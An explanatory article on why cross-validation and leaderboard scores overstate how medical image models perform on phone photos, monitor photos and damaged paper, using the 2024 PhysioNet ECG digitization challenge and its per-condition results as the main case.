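# Why validation scores overstate how medical image models perform on phone photos, monitor photos and damaged paper

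## What a validation score measures and what it leaves out

A medical image model is a computer program that interprets a picture, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina or a scan of a printed electrocardiogram (ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity). It may return a diagnosis, a probability of disease or, for ECGs, the voltage signal behind the printed line. Developers train the model by machine learning, which means running it on many images whose right answers they already know and adjusting its internal settings until its answers match. They then report how well it does on images they did not use for training, and readers tend to take that score as a forecast of how the model will do in a clinic.

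A validation score predicts how a model will perform on images like those used to compute the score. A model developed on flatbed scans may later receive phone photos taken at a bedside, photos of a computer monitor, or pictures of creased and stained paper. Researchers call such a difference between development images and later images a distribution shift, and an image of a kind missing from the development data an out-of-distribution image. The shifts that matter most here are in the capture condition, or how someone obtained the image, which includes whether they used a scanner or a phone, whether they captured paper or a monitor, the lighting, the angle, and the state of the paper.

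### Training, validation and hidden test images

Developers normally divide their images into three sets. Training images set the model's internal parameters. Validation images help developers choose between designs, decide when to stop training, and fix the threshold above which the model reports disease. Test images are used once, at the end, to score the final model. Authors use these names loosely. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial for biomedical researchers, counts any images that influence a choice as development data, whatever they are called. A validation score here means a model's score on images held out from its own development data and used to judge or choose the model.

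Competitions add a safeguard by having the organisers score the models on a hidden test set. In CheXpert, a public competition for reading chest X-rays, teams submitted executable code and the organisers ran it on images that the teams could not open, as Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) describe in *CheXternal*. This stops teams from tuning their models to the test images, but those images may still come from the same hospital and scanner as the training images. If so, a high score only shows that the model works well on images from that hospital and scanner. External validation tests the finished model on data from a source that played no part in its development.

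### Cross-validation, step by step

Setting aside a fixed validation set wastes images, which is a serious cost when a dataset has only a few hundred patients. Cross-validation lets every image serve in both roles. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ECG images and chooses *k* = 10. The developer shuffles the images and deals them into ten groups, or folds, of 100. A first model trains on folds 2 to 10 and predicts the 100 images of fold 1. A second model starts from scratch, trains on every fold except fold 2, and predicts fold 2. After ten rounds each image has exactly one prediction, from a model that never trained on it. The cross-validation score is the average over all of them:

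score = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ

where *n* is the number of images and sᵢ is the score of image *i* under the model whose training left out that image's fold. Developers often refine the dealing so that each fold has the same share of sick patients (stratification), or so that all images of one patient land in the same fold (grouping).

The average score comes from ten models, but the developer usually ships an eleventh, trained on all 1,000 images. For ordinary linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that the procedure estimates the average error of models fitted to many hypothetical datasets from the same population, and only weakly tracks the error of the one model in hand. The usual error bars are also too narrow, because the folds share most of their training data, which makes their scores correlated. In one simulation with 90 observations, intervals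 that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The method also assumes that new images come from the same population as the dataset, which is false when the dataset contains clean scans and the new image is a phone photo of a stained printout.

### Decibels, AUROC and F-measure

A score also depends on the metric. ECG digitization, the recovery of the voltage-over-time signal from a picture of a printed or displayed ECG, uses the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Krones, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Hough Transform and Deep Learning Approaches to Reconstruct ECG Signals*, whose entry won a 2024 competition with 12.15 decibels (dB) on hidden scans after 17.02 dB in cross-validation, give the formula as

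SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ yᵢ² / Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² )

where yᵢ is the true voltage at instant *i* and ŷᵢ is the model's value. The numerator is the power of the signal and the denominator is the power of the error. To turn decibels back into a proportion, one computes 10 to the power of −SNR/10.

| SNR | Error power as a share of signal power | Root-mean-square error as a share of the signal's root-mean-square voltage |
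|---|---|---|
| 17 dB | 2% | 14% |
| 12 dB | 6% | 25% |
| 5 dB | 32% | 56% |
| 0 dB | 100% | 100% |
| −1 dB | 126% | 112% |

A program that answers zero volts everywhere has an error equal to the signal and so scores 0 dB. Krones and colleagues call this a surprisingly strong baseline. It is hard to beat because an ECG is mostly flat with tall, narrow peaks. If a model draws every peak perfectly but slightly too late to overlap the true one, the error contains each peak twice, once where it is missing and once where it should not be, and the score is 10 · log₁₀(1/2), or about −3 dB. A trace with the right timing and twice the right height scores 0 dB. A reconstruction can look convincing and still score no better than a flat line. During the contest, the competition's organisers reduced this problem by aligning the predicted and true signals, within limits, before scoring.

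Averaging decibel scores can understate the error. If one ECG scores 20 dB (error power 1% of signal power) and another scores 0 dB (100%), the mean score is 10 dB, which corresponds to an error of 10%. The mean error is 50.5%, or about 3 dB. Because the logarithm compresses large errors, the mean of decibel scores is never lower than the decibel value of the mean error, and a few very good reconstructions can raise the average enough to hide some useless ones.

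Models that detect disease need other metrics, such as the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the ranking, the AUROC would not change if poor lighting raised the model's output by the same amount for every patient. But a threshold chosen on clean images might then flag nearly everyone.

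The F-measure depends on a threshold. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of diseased cases that the model finds). This equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true alarms, FP false alarms and FN missed cases. In a constructed example from Baygin and colleagues, a model finds 68 of 100 diseased cases and raises 4 false alarms among 100 healthy ones, for an F-measure of 79%. With 1,900 healthy people instead of 100, the same model at the same threshold raises 76 false alarms and its F-measure drops to 56%, while its AUROC stays at 0.934.

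### Two gaps between the score and later performance

When a model meets a new kind of image, the error of its validation score is the difference between what it scores there and what the validation score promised. That difference splits into two parts:

error = (score on new images of the same kind − validation score) + (score on the new kind of image − score on new images of the same kind)

We can call the two brackets the *same-kind gap* and the *shift gap*. In an invented example, a model's accuracy is 90% on the validation set, 88% on fresh scans from the same clinic, and 70% on phone photos. The same-kind gap is −2 points and the shift gap is −18, so the validation score overstates accuracy on phone photos by 20 points.

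More folds and more data make a validation score a better estimate of the final model's accuracy on new images of the same kind. Each model trains on 80% of the images with five folds, 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so adding folds makes the tested models more like the final one. Adding images reduces the random variation in the score. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 independent test images and 0.3 points on 10,000. The number of folds has less effect on this variation. In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) derived an exact expression for the variance of a cross-validated score and found that, to a first approximation, it does not depend on the number of folds.

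Neither more folds nor more scans directly addresses the shift gap, which is the difference between the final model's accuracy on scans and its accuracy on phone photos. Dividing the same scans into a hundred folds instead of ten doesn't change the final model, so its accuracy on phone photos stays the same. Extra scans do change the model and may improve its accuracy on both scans and photos, but they include no photos, so they don't specifically train the model to narrow the gap. If the gap grew, the validation score would not show it. In the invented example, a hundred times more scans might give an accurate validation score of 88% with very narrow error bars, while accuracy on phone photos could still be 70%.

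The split simplifies one that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built new test sets for two well-known collections of everyday photographs, following the original methods as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took pictures from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period, and gave the labellers the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap (from years of tuning on the old test images), a distribution gap (from a difference between old and new images) and random sampling error, which a new test set of 10,000 images limits to about one point either way. They could not separate adaptivity from distribution for a single model, but they could look for a pattern across many. If tuning had caused the drop, recent and heavily tuned models should have lost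 the most. Instead, the best models on the old images lost slightly less than the others, so the team concluded that the new images were somewhat harder. Since accuracy fell this much on images chosen to match the originals, there is little reason to expect it to hold up when images come from a phone instead of a scanner.

### Why a score comes out too high

Several separate faults inflate validation scores, and they call for different repairs.

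The most common data leak is having images from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans tissue as a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices look nearly identical. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) trained one model design on a set of retinal OCT images, splitting the data in two ways. Accuracy was 90% when they assigned individual slices at random and 60% when they kept each patient's or volume's slices together. The size of this effect varies a great deal. A person's two eyes resemble each other far less than adjacent slices do, and when Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) put one eye in the training set and the other in the test set, in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition*, the average AUROC across diseases rose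 by only 1.2 points.

Choosing the best of many models on the same validation images inflates the score even when no patient has images in both the training and validation sets. Baygin and colleagues imagine 50 models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, tested on 200 images. The best of the 50 should score about 91% by luck alone, and a developer who picks it will report that figure. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated artificial datasets of 40 samples in which the labels had no connection with the measurements, then used cross-validation to pick the best settings for a classifier. With one type of classifier, 38% of the datasets gave an estimated error below 30%, although the true error was 50%. They recommend nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice of settings inside every training portion, so that the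 outer fold tests the whole procedure, including that choice. The inflation is worst on small datasets, and the ImageNet results suggest that a decade of tuning on tens of thousands of images caused little of it.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has nothing to do with the disease or the signal. If the training and held-out images share the shortcut, testing on the held-out images does not reveal it. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier only on file properties, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings, and not on anatomy. On a set of children's chest X-rays, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy cases) of 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation. On the dataset's official test images, which did not share the pattern,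 it scored 0.496, which is chance level. Neural networks don't receive file sizes as input, but they do receive the traces that different equipment leaves in the pixels. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that COVID-19 X-ray models relied on hospital-specific markers.

A change in capture conditions can make a model perform badly even if its developers made none of these mistakes. They may have kept patients separate, nested the model selection properly and built a model that reads the actual trace, but trained it on images without glare. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with made-up figures for three hospitals with different devices. Cross-validation on the mixed data gives 93%, while training on two hospitals and testing on the third gives 89%, 80% and 61%, depending on which hospital is left out.

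Shared patients and lucky choices contribute to the same-kind gap, so the score would drop on new patients from the same clinic or on a fresh hidden test set. Shortcuts and capture conditions contribute to the shift gap. New images from the same source have the same shortcuts and lighting, so the score stays high until the source changes. A good score on a hidden test set from the same source therefore doesn't rule out a shift gap.

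### What a phone and a monitor add to an image

Rajpurkar and colleagues list the ways photography can alter an X-ray image: changed viewing angles, variable lighting, glare, rotation, shifts in position, blur, and moiré (rippling bands). Most of these also affect photos of printed ECGs, and they measurably harm digitization because the program must read distances off the page.

A photo taken at an angle turns the rectangular page into a trapezoid, so a millimetre at the far edge covers fewer pixels than one at the near edge. On standard ECG paper, one millimetre across represents 0.04 seconds and one millimetre up represents 0.1 millivolts. A 2% error in the horizontal scale displaces the last heartbeat of a ten-second strip by 0.2 seconds, roughly twice the width of the heartbeat's main spike. Each misplaced peak then counts as an error twice in the SNR, once where the peak should be and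 once where it appears instead. Because the displacement grows along the strip, shifting the whole signal can't correct it.

Photographing a chart with a phone can damage the image in ways that the person sending it to a colleague will hardly notice. Simple rules for telling ink from paper fail under uneven light, because paper in shadow can be darker than ink under a lamp. Glare is worse, because where a reflection saturates the sensor, the camera records plain white and the trace is lost. Blur from poor focus or an unsteady hand spreads a thin line over several pixels and rounds off narrow peaks. Compression discards fine detail and leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges, which are common in an ECG trace, and a messaging app may compress the photo again. The phone also adjusts exposure, white balance and contrast automatically, and *Towards Efficient and Scale-Robust Ultra-High-Definition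 Image Demoireing* (2022) treats the resulting colour changes as a separate form of damage.

A monitor photo, meaning a phone photograph of an image on a screen, can also contain moiré patterns. *Moiré Photo Restoration Using Multiresolution Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) attributes these to misalignment between the screen's pixel grid and the camera sensor's. The two grids interfere much as two slightly mistuned notes produce a slow beat. Ignoring colour, suppose the screen's pixels are 1.05 sensor pixels apart when projected onto the sensor. The grids then realign every 1/(1 − 1/1.05) = 21 sensor pixels, and the photo shows bands of that width. If the phone moves back until the spacing is 1.02, the bands widen to 51 pixels, so a change of about 3% in spacing more than doubles their width.

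A mosaic of tiny filters lets each camera sensor pixel record only red, green or blue, and each screen pixel consists of separate coloured dots. *AIM 2019 Challenge on Image Demoireing* (2019) attributes screen moiré to interference between these two layouts. The layouts misalign in different places for each colour, which tints the bands.

Moiré depends little on what the screen displays. In an experiment reported in *Fabric Image Demoiréing Benchmark from Synthesis to Restoration* (2026), the pattern stayed largely the same when the displayed picture changed. The equipment matters much more. *UniDemoiré* (2025) lists the sensor's pixel density, the lens's focal length and the spacing of the screen's dots as factors, along with the phone's position. A thousand monitor photos taken with one phone on a stand in front of one screen could therefore show a thousand different ECGs with nearly the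 same moiré pattern.

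## The 2024 PhysioNet Challenge and its hidden set of photographed, stained and mouldy ECGs

PhysioNet, a public archive of physiological recordings, runs the yearly George B. Moody PhysioNet Challenge. In 2024 it invited teams to recover the voltage signal from images of ECGs, name the heart conditions in them, or do both. *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' conference paper, reports 62 teams and 568 submitted programs. The organisers scored the programs on hidden images of pages they had printed, soaked in water, stained with coffee and soy sauce, and left to go mouldy. They published a separate score for each capture condition.

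### What a paper ECG looks like and why hospitals want the signal back

An ECG machine measures voltages between electrodes on the chest and limbs and combines them into twelve signals, called leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different directions. The most common printout arranges the leads in three rows and four columns, with 2.5 seconds of each, and adds a ten-second strip of one lead along the bottom for judging the rhythm. The millimetre grid behind the trace has heavier lines every 5 mm, equal to 0.2 seconds horizontally and 0.5 millivolts vertically. A digitizing program has to find the trace, work out which lead each piece belongs to, and use the grid to convert pixels into seconds and millivolts.

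Billions of ECGs exist only on paper, on microfilm or as scanned images, according to *ECG-Image-Database* (Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the hidden images. Most software for interpreting ECGs needs the signal and can't read a page. Scanning an archive preserves the images but doesn't make them searchable for abnormal rhythms. New machines still produce printouts and PDFs, which are often the only way to move a recording to another system because manufacturers use proprietary formats. Doctors also photograph ECGs on paper and monitors to show colleagues.

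The scale is easy to recover from a full-page scan. At *D* dots per inch, an inch of paper covers *D* pixels and 1.016 seconds, so the scan holds *D*/1.016 samples per second. At 72 dots per inch, that is only 71 samples per second. Reyna and colleagues recommend scanning at 150 dots per inch or more to get at least 125 samples per second. In a phone photo, the number of pixels per inch of paper depends on the camera's position, so a program that takes its scale from the resolution setting could fail on nearly every photo even if it works on every scan. The program must instead measure the grid in the picture itself.

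### Training images drawn by software

The Challenge's public data came from PTB-XL, a collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs from 18,869 patients. German researchers had recorded them on one manufacturer's machines between 1989 and 1996. PTB-XL contains digital signals with diagnoses, so teams had to make images from the signals themselves, using a free program called ECG-Image-Kit.

ECG-Image-Kit draws a recorded signal on an ECG grid and then damages the picture. It imitates creases with evenly spaced, blurred lines, and wrinkles with a paper-like texture stitched together from patches. It can also rotate the page, tilt it as if photographed from the side, add noise and handwriting, and shift the colours to imitate ageing. This gives an unlimited supply of images for which the right answer is known exactly. Jammoul, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Layout-Invariant U-Net Segmentation for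 Time-Series Reconstruction from Noisy ECG Images*, generated 108,995 images from PTB-XL. Chou and González (2024), in *Dual Deep Learning System to Digitize and Classify 12-lead ECGs*, generated more than 336,000 from several collections.

Simulation limits a model's training to the kinds of damage that somebody thought to include. Reyna and colleagues list neither glare nor moiré among the program's effects. Teams also switched effects off. For example, Kang and Wen (2024) left out rotation in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Simultaneous Digitization and Classification of Electrocardiogram Images* because they took the Challenge to be mainly about "normal" ECG images.

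### How the organisers made the hidden images

The hidden collection, ECG-Image-Database, has 35,595 images of 1,977 ECGs, about 18 per ECG. The organisers took 977 of the ECGs from PTB-XL and 1,000 from patients of Emory Healthcare in the US state of Georgia. Some of the images exist only as software drawings, so fewer than 35,595 are real photos or scans.

The organisers first drew every ECG with ECG-Image-Kit, in its default layout and with a red grid. They put a QR code holding the file name in the corner of each page so that they could later match each picture to its signal. They printed the pages on a laser printer, scanned them in colour on a Brother office scanner, and scanned them again in greyscale. Then they photographed the clean pages under office ceiling lights, using an iPhone 12, an iPhone 13 Mini and a Samsung S10+ for the PTB-XL pages and a Samsung Galaxy S20 FE for the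 Emory ones. Some photos include faint shadows of the phone or the person holding it.

The team then soaked the prints in water, stained them with coffee and soy sauce, and left them under a ceiling fan for about 12 hours. They ironed the batches that were still wet, which scorched some pages. They photographed the stained PTB-XL pages, most of them still damp, with the Samsung S10+ in sunlight, in partial shade and under ceiling lights. The photographers' only instructions were to fit the whole page in the frame and to take pictures that people familiar with ECGs would find acceptable.

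The team then sealed the damp pages in envelopes, about a hundred to each, and stored them in a humid place for six weeks. Many grew mould, which sometimes covered parts of the trace, but pages that had dried completely before packing grew none. The results tables list this whole group as "deteriorated". The brittle sheets jammed the scanner, which creased many and destroyed two. The team reprinted those two and stained them again. They scanned the sheets in colour and in black and white, then photographed them with an iPhone 11 and a Galaxy S20 FE.

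For the monitor photos, they displayed the original drawings on a 22-inch Lenovo screen and photographed it with a Samsung S22 Ultra from 10 to 15 inches away, varying the angle and the room's lighting. Reyna and colleagues note that, besides moiré, photographing a screen can distort colours and detail because the phone's short exposure isn't synchronised with the screen, which redraws itself 60 or more times a second. They used only one screen and one phone, so the monitor scores may not hold for other devices.

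### Public heartbeats on hidden paper

A model can do worse on a hidden test set because of new patients or new pictures. If the organisers' documents are accurate, new patients can't explain the drops in the Challenge's published scores, because the hidden recordings used for those scores were also in the public training set. The rules on PhysioNet's *Digitization and Classification of ECG Images* web page gave teams all 21,799 PTB-XL recordings for training, and the winners, Krones and colleagues, cross-validated on all of them. The organisers sampled their 977 hidden PTB-XL recordings from the same collection, and neither of their papers mentions withdrawing them from the public set. The 1,000 Emory ECGs were private, but the conference paper states that both the leaderboard and the extended scores use PTB-XL images only. One sentence in the rules conflicts with this account by saying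 that the hidden data would come from "additional databases", which fits the Emory ECGs but not the PTB-XL ones.

So the teams already had the true signal for every ECG behind the published scores, along with the drawing software and its default layout. They did not have the printed sheets or the pictures of them. If the overlap had any effect, it helped the models. The difference between a team's own validation score and its hidden score is therefore mostly a shift gap, caused by printing, damage and capture.

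The photos and scans are no longer secret. The organisers promised to release them, and *How Robust Are ECG Image Digitizers to Image Damage?* (Qasmi and Ali) describes a set of 977 PTB-XL recordings with images, available on the competition site Kaggle, so anyone building a newer system can train on it.

### Two groups of scores from different models

PhysioNet published a leaderboard score for each team and, for most teams, eight further scores by capture condition. The leaderboard scores and the condition scores come from different models, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading.

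The leaderboard score decided the ranking. Each team could have up to ten entries scored between May and August 2024, and the organisers kept its best result on colour and greyscale scans of clean PTB-XL pages. When PhysioNet opened this phase, it told teams to expect "actual scans or photographs of paper ECGs", but the leaderboard used only scans. A team could therefore improve its score with each of its ten entries without learning that its program failed on photos.

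After the deadline each team picked one entry, and the organisers scored it on all eight conditions. *Results for the 2024 Challenge*, published by PhysioNet, describes these models as "retrained on the full test set". This is probably a slip for "training set", as taken literally it means the models were trained on the images used to test them. Under the rules, the organisers were to rerun each team's code on the full training set, and models trained on the hidden photos would hardly have scored below a flat line on them. In a message to teams on 25 September, PhysioNet explained the difference as one between a team's highest-scoring entry and the entry it chose for final scoring, and didn't mention retraining.

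The choice of model made little difference for most teams. The second-placed team, BAPORLab, scored 5.49 dB on the leaderboard and averaged 5.48 dB across its two clean-scan scores in the later group. But USST_Med fell from 2.20 dB to −0.06 dB on the same kinds of scan, and the winner fell from 12.15 dB to 4.20 dB. For these two teams, the difference between a leaderboard score and a phone score would reflect a change of model as well as a change of camera. Comparisons between conditions are safest within the later group, where one model per team produced all eight scores.

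The conference paper misprints the formula for SNR, with the error on top of the fraction and the signal underneath, which could confuse anyone trying to reproduce the numbers. Under that formula, a reconstruction with an error power of 1% of the signal power would score −20 dB, although the paper describes higher scores as better. The results fit the formula given earlier, which has the signal on top. The alignment before scoring could shift a reconstruction by up to half a second and one millivolt.

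### Scores by capture condition

PhysioNet lists 16 ranked teams for digitization and gives scores by condition for 11 of them. The table shows six of those 11, but not the winner. It also includes ECGénie, an unranked team whose scores Jammoul and colleagues report in their own paper. All values are in decibels.

| Capture condition | BAPORLab | Ahus AI Lab | ECGénie | Inventec AIC | Revenger | PapyrusECG | VinUniTeam |
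|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour scan, clean paper | 6.22 | 3.32 | 5.18 | 4.10 | −0.15 | 1.21 | −0.07 |
| Greyscale scan, clean paper | 4.74 | 2.78 | 4.89 | −2.57 | −1.27 | −11.78 | −0.06 |
| Phone photo, clean paper | −0.26 | 0.14 | −4.94 | −4.57 | −9.02 | −11.96 | −0.03 |
| Phone photo, stained paper | −1.12 | −0.35 | −5.75 | −5.11 | −8.55 | −12.64 | −0.03 |
| Phone photo, deteriorated paper | 0.81 | 0.79 | −1.98 | −3.78 | −6.40 | −8.89 | −0.03 |
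| Colour scan, deteriorated paper | 0.91 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −2.16 | −1.64 | −1.55 | −0.03 |
| Black-and-white scan, deteriorated paper | 0.36 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −2.80 | −3.56 | −10.93 | −0.03 |
| Monitor photo | 0.12 | −0.51 | −7.77 | −2.45 | −6.53 | −11.65 | −0.05 |

No ranked team scored above zero on phone photos of stained paper. VinUniTeam scored best, at −0.03 dB, and its scores barely change from one condition to the next. A score of −0.03 dB means the error power was 0.7% above the signal power, which is about what a nearly flat line would give, so its program must have output almost nothing. USST_Med and TimeBeater both scored exactly −0.375 dB on all six conditions with photos or damaged paper, which would be very hard to do if their output depended on the image. VinUniTeam finished ninth, ahead of PapyrusECG, which recovered some signal from colour scans but finished fifteenth.

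The scoring rule may have further favoured programs that left out parts of the signal. The organisers excluded missing samples from the sum and scaled the score to account for them. If they multiplied the score by the share of samples present, as seems likely, gaps would move a negative score closer to zero, so a program that omitted half of a bad reconstruction would score higher than one that output all of it.

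Among the programs that read the page, phone photos lowered scores more than damaged paper did. BAPORLab's score was 6.5 dB lower on phone photos of clean paper than on colour scans of it, and 5.3 dB lower on scans of deteriorated paper. The phone photos also lowered scores more for the other five teams in the table with usable output. PapyrusECG's score fell by 13.2 dB with the phone and 2.8 dB with the damaged paper. The phone photos were ordinary pictures of undamaged sheets in an office.

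All six teams scored higher on phone photos of deteriorated pages than on phone photos of clean ones. This is probably because the organisers photographed the two sets with different phones and on different occasions, since mould is unlikely to make a trace easier to read. Each condition combines paper, phone, photographer and lighting, so a difference in scores between two sets of phone photos can't be attributed to the paper alone.

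Averaging over the conditions hides most of this variation. BAPORLab's mean over all eight is 1.47 dB, the best of the top three, but nearly all of that comes from the two kinds of clean scan. Its mean over the other six is 0.14 dB, which means the error is about as large as the signal. The organisers also tried PMcardio, a commercial app, which beat the Challenge entries, but its performance varied between conditions too.

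### What the teams expected from their own tests

Several teams reported a score on images they had held out themselves, nearly all generated with ECG-Image-Kit. The hidden-set scores here come from the leaderboard and cover real scans of clean paper, the easiest of the physical conditions.

| Team | Images in the team's own test | Own score (dB) | Hidden scans (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGénie | Distorted drawings, five-fold cross-validation | 10.33 | 5.04 |
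| PapyrusECG | 1,500 distorted drawings | 3.10 | −5.19 |
| Inventec AIC | Drawings in three levels of difficulty | 1.48 | 0.40 |
| Revenger | Distorted drawings | 1.21 | −0.73 |
| mins-eth | 100 clean drawings | 7.93 | 0.89 |
| mins-eth, another model | 50 real scans | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| wavie ABI | Drawings with settings absent from training | 1.68 | 5.47 |

ECGénie's cross-validation score varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.47 dB. On the hidden scans, its score dropped by more than eleven times that amount. The folds differed only in which drawings they held, so their spread didn't measure the effect of printing and scanning. Jammoul and colleagues attribute the errors to geometry. Even when their network had separated the trace from the background very well, small mistakes in estimating the resolution, straightening the page or correcting the perspective ruined the signal.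 This would also explain why the same program fell to −4.94 dB on phone photos and −7.77 dB on monitor photos, where perspective is a much bigger problem than in scans.

PapyrusECG failed for a simpler reason. In *Fusion of Deep Learning and Rule-Based Techniques for Enhanced Paper-Based ECG Digitization*, Kazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) blame a shortage of black-and-white training images, and the official scores support this. Their program scored 1.21 dB on colour scans of clean pages and −11.78 dB on greyscale scans of the same pages. Their held-out drawings were as short of black-and-white examples as their training drawings, so the validation score could not reveal the weakness.

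Inventec AIC had the same problem. Its score fell from 1.48 dB in validation to 0.40 dB on the hidden set, but results varied widely by type of image. The entry that the organisers scored by condition reached 4.10 dB on colour scans, well above its validation score, and −2.57 dB on greyscale. Chou and González had tested for camera angle by rotating and tilting their drawings, which lowered the score from 2.29 dB to 1.49 dB. Real phone photos lowered it from 4.10 dB to −4.57 dB, a drop more than ten times as large. Part of this drop came from mix-ups between leads, because even a perfectly recovered trace scores badly if the program labels it as the wrong lead.

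According to the database paper, the organisers drew the hidden pages with four columns and a single strip of lead II. Kang and Wen (team Revenger) used the same layout for their training drawings. They suspected that the hidden pages had other layouts, perhaps with additional long strips at the bottom, but this is unlikely given the organisers' description.

Shang, Hutter and Zhang (2024), in *Automated Digitization of Paper ECG Records Using Convolutional Networks*, printed and scanned some pages of their own. They scored 7.93 dB on clean drawings and 0.70 dB on 50 real scans, and describe this as a failure to generalize. But the two scores come from differently trained models. The model tested on real scans reached only 1.76 dB on its own training images, compared with 8.74 dB for the other model, so most of the gap was already present in training. The score on the 50 real scans was within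 0.2 dB of the hidden result, while the score on 100 clean drawings was 7 dB too high. One close match could be luck, but testing on 50 scans took little work.

Validation on harsh images can also understate performance on clean scans. In *WAVIE*, Verlyck, Dillon and colleagues (2024) tested their program on ten groups of drawings, six of which used settings absent from the training images. One group had two columns instead of four. Another had a resolution of 40 dots per inch, which gives about 39 samples per second, less than a third of the recommended minimum. The program scored 1.68 dB on this mixture and 5.47 dB on the hidden scans, where it placed third. The organisers have no scores for this team on photos, so nobody knows whether the harsher training and testing helped there.

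Verlyck and colleagues also report a median of 7.86 dB, well above their mean of 1.68 dB, so a minority of very bad reconstructions must have lowered the mean. The spread at PapyrusECG was similar, with a standard deviation of 7.1 dB around a mean of 3.1 dB. A mean of 2 or 3 dB can come from a program that reads most pages tolerably and fails completely on some. Such a program needs different repairs from one that reads every page badly.

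### Diagnosis held up better than digitization

The second task was to assign each ECG to any of eleven classes, such as atrial fibrillation, an old heart attack or a normal trace. The score was the F-measure, averaged over the classes. Reyna and colleagues give the three best teams' results on clean scans and on all eight conditions together:

| Team | Clean scans | All conditions |
|---|---|---|
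| AIMED | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Inventec AIC | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| BAPORLab | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Inventec AIC's classifier scored 0.779 on colour scans of clean paper, 0.697 on phone photos of the same pages and 0.726 on monitor photos. The team's digitizer fell from 4.10 dB on the scans to −4.57 dB on the phone photos and −2.45 dB on the monitor photos. The classifier worked directly on the image, not on the digitized signal. It needed to recognise patterns such as irregular spacing between beats, which remain visible when a page is slightly stretched or tilted. But a digitizer that misjudges the scale by the same amount puts every later peak in the wrong place. Losing colour lowered the classifier's score more than phone photography did, to 0.628 on greyscale scans of clean paper.

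The two drops can't be compared directly, because F-measures run from 0 to 1 and decibels have no lower limit. The overlap with PTB-XL also matters more for classification. The hidden patients' diagnoses were public along with their signals, and a classifier trained on drawings of the same ECGs might partly recognise them. That may be one reason why Inventec's classifier did better on hidden colour scans than in its own evaluation, where it scored 0.728 on recordings it had not trained on. The extended scores could therefore overstate how well classifiers would do on new patients, even if they are a fair measure of performance on new photos.

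Despite the overlap, Kang and Wen's classifier fell from an F-measure of 0.45 on their own validation images to 0.33 on the hidden ones. Luck may account for some of the drop, because they had compared four versions of their network at four thresholds on one set of validation images and reported the best of the sixteen results.

### The organisers' doubts about SNR

Some teams with negative SNR scores came close to the best F-measures. Reyna and colleagues suggest that a program may not need to recover the signal to make a diagnosis, or that SNR may be a poor measure of the recovered signal's quality. They think the second explanation is more likely. Inventec's results fit the first at least as well, because a classifier that bypasses the digitizer can succeed no matter how bad the digitized signal is.

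Their objection to SNR still has merit. The tall spikes of the heartbeat carry most of the signal's power, so errors there dominate the score, but doctors often look at low, flat stretches. One of these is the ST segment, just after the spike, which can rise during a heart attack. Suppose a program draws everything perfectly except the ST segment, which it places 0.1 millivolts too low for a tenth of a second in each 0.8-second beat. If the signal's root-mean-square voltage is 0.25 millivolts, the error power is 2% of the signal power and the score is 17 dB. That is higher than any team achieved on the hidden images, even though the program may have erased the sign of a heart attack.

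A poor score can also make the harm look worse than it is. If a small error in the time scale shifts the spikes, a doctor could still recognise the rhythm but should not trust the measured intervals.

In the database paper, Reyna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the diagnostically important parts of the beat. They expect scores of about 20 to 30 dB to be good enough for building diagnostic models, but no ranked team reached that range under any condition. Another approach is to compare the measurements doctors take from an ECG. *ECG-Image-Kit*, the paper that introduced the drawing software, compared the width of the main spike, the time between beats and the QT interval (from the start of the spike to the end of the wave that follows it) in the recovered and original signals. The same comparison on the hidden photos would show which of the failed reconstructions a doctor could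 still use.

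## The winning ECG entry, from cross-validation to phone photos

SignalSavants, a team from the University of Oxford, won the digitization task with more than twice the runner-up's score. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers win international AI competition* calls the entry a "robust solution" that lets healthcare providers digitize decades of old paper ECGs. Krones and colleagues, who built it, are more cautious in their own paper, which reports scores below zero on phone photos and monitor photos. Their program has three stages, only the second of which is trained on images.

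### From picture to signal in three stages

The team used ECG-Image-Kit to generate at least four images of each PTB-XL recording, choosing distortions at random and rotating the page by up to 30 degrees. They cross-validated on these images using the ten stratified folds that PTB-XL's creators recommend, so no fold contained a scan or a photo.

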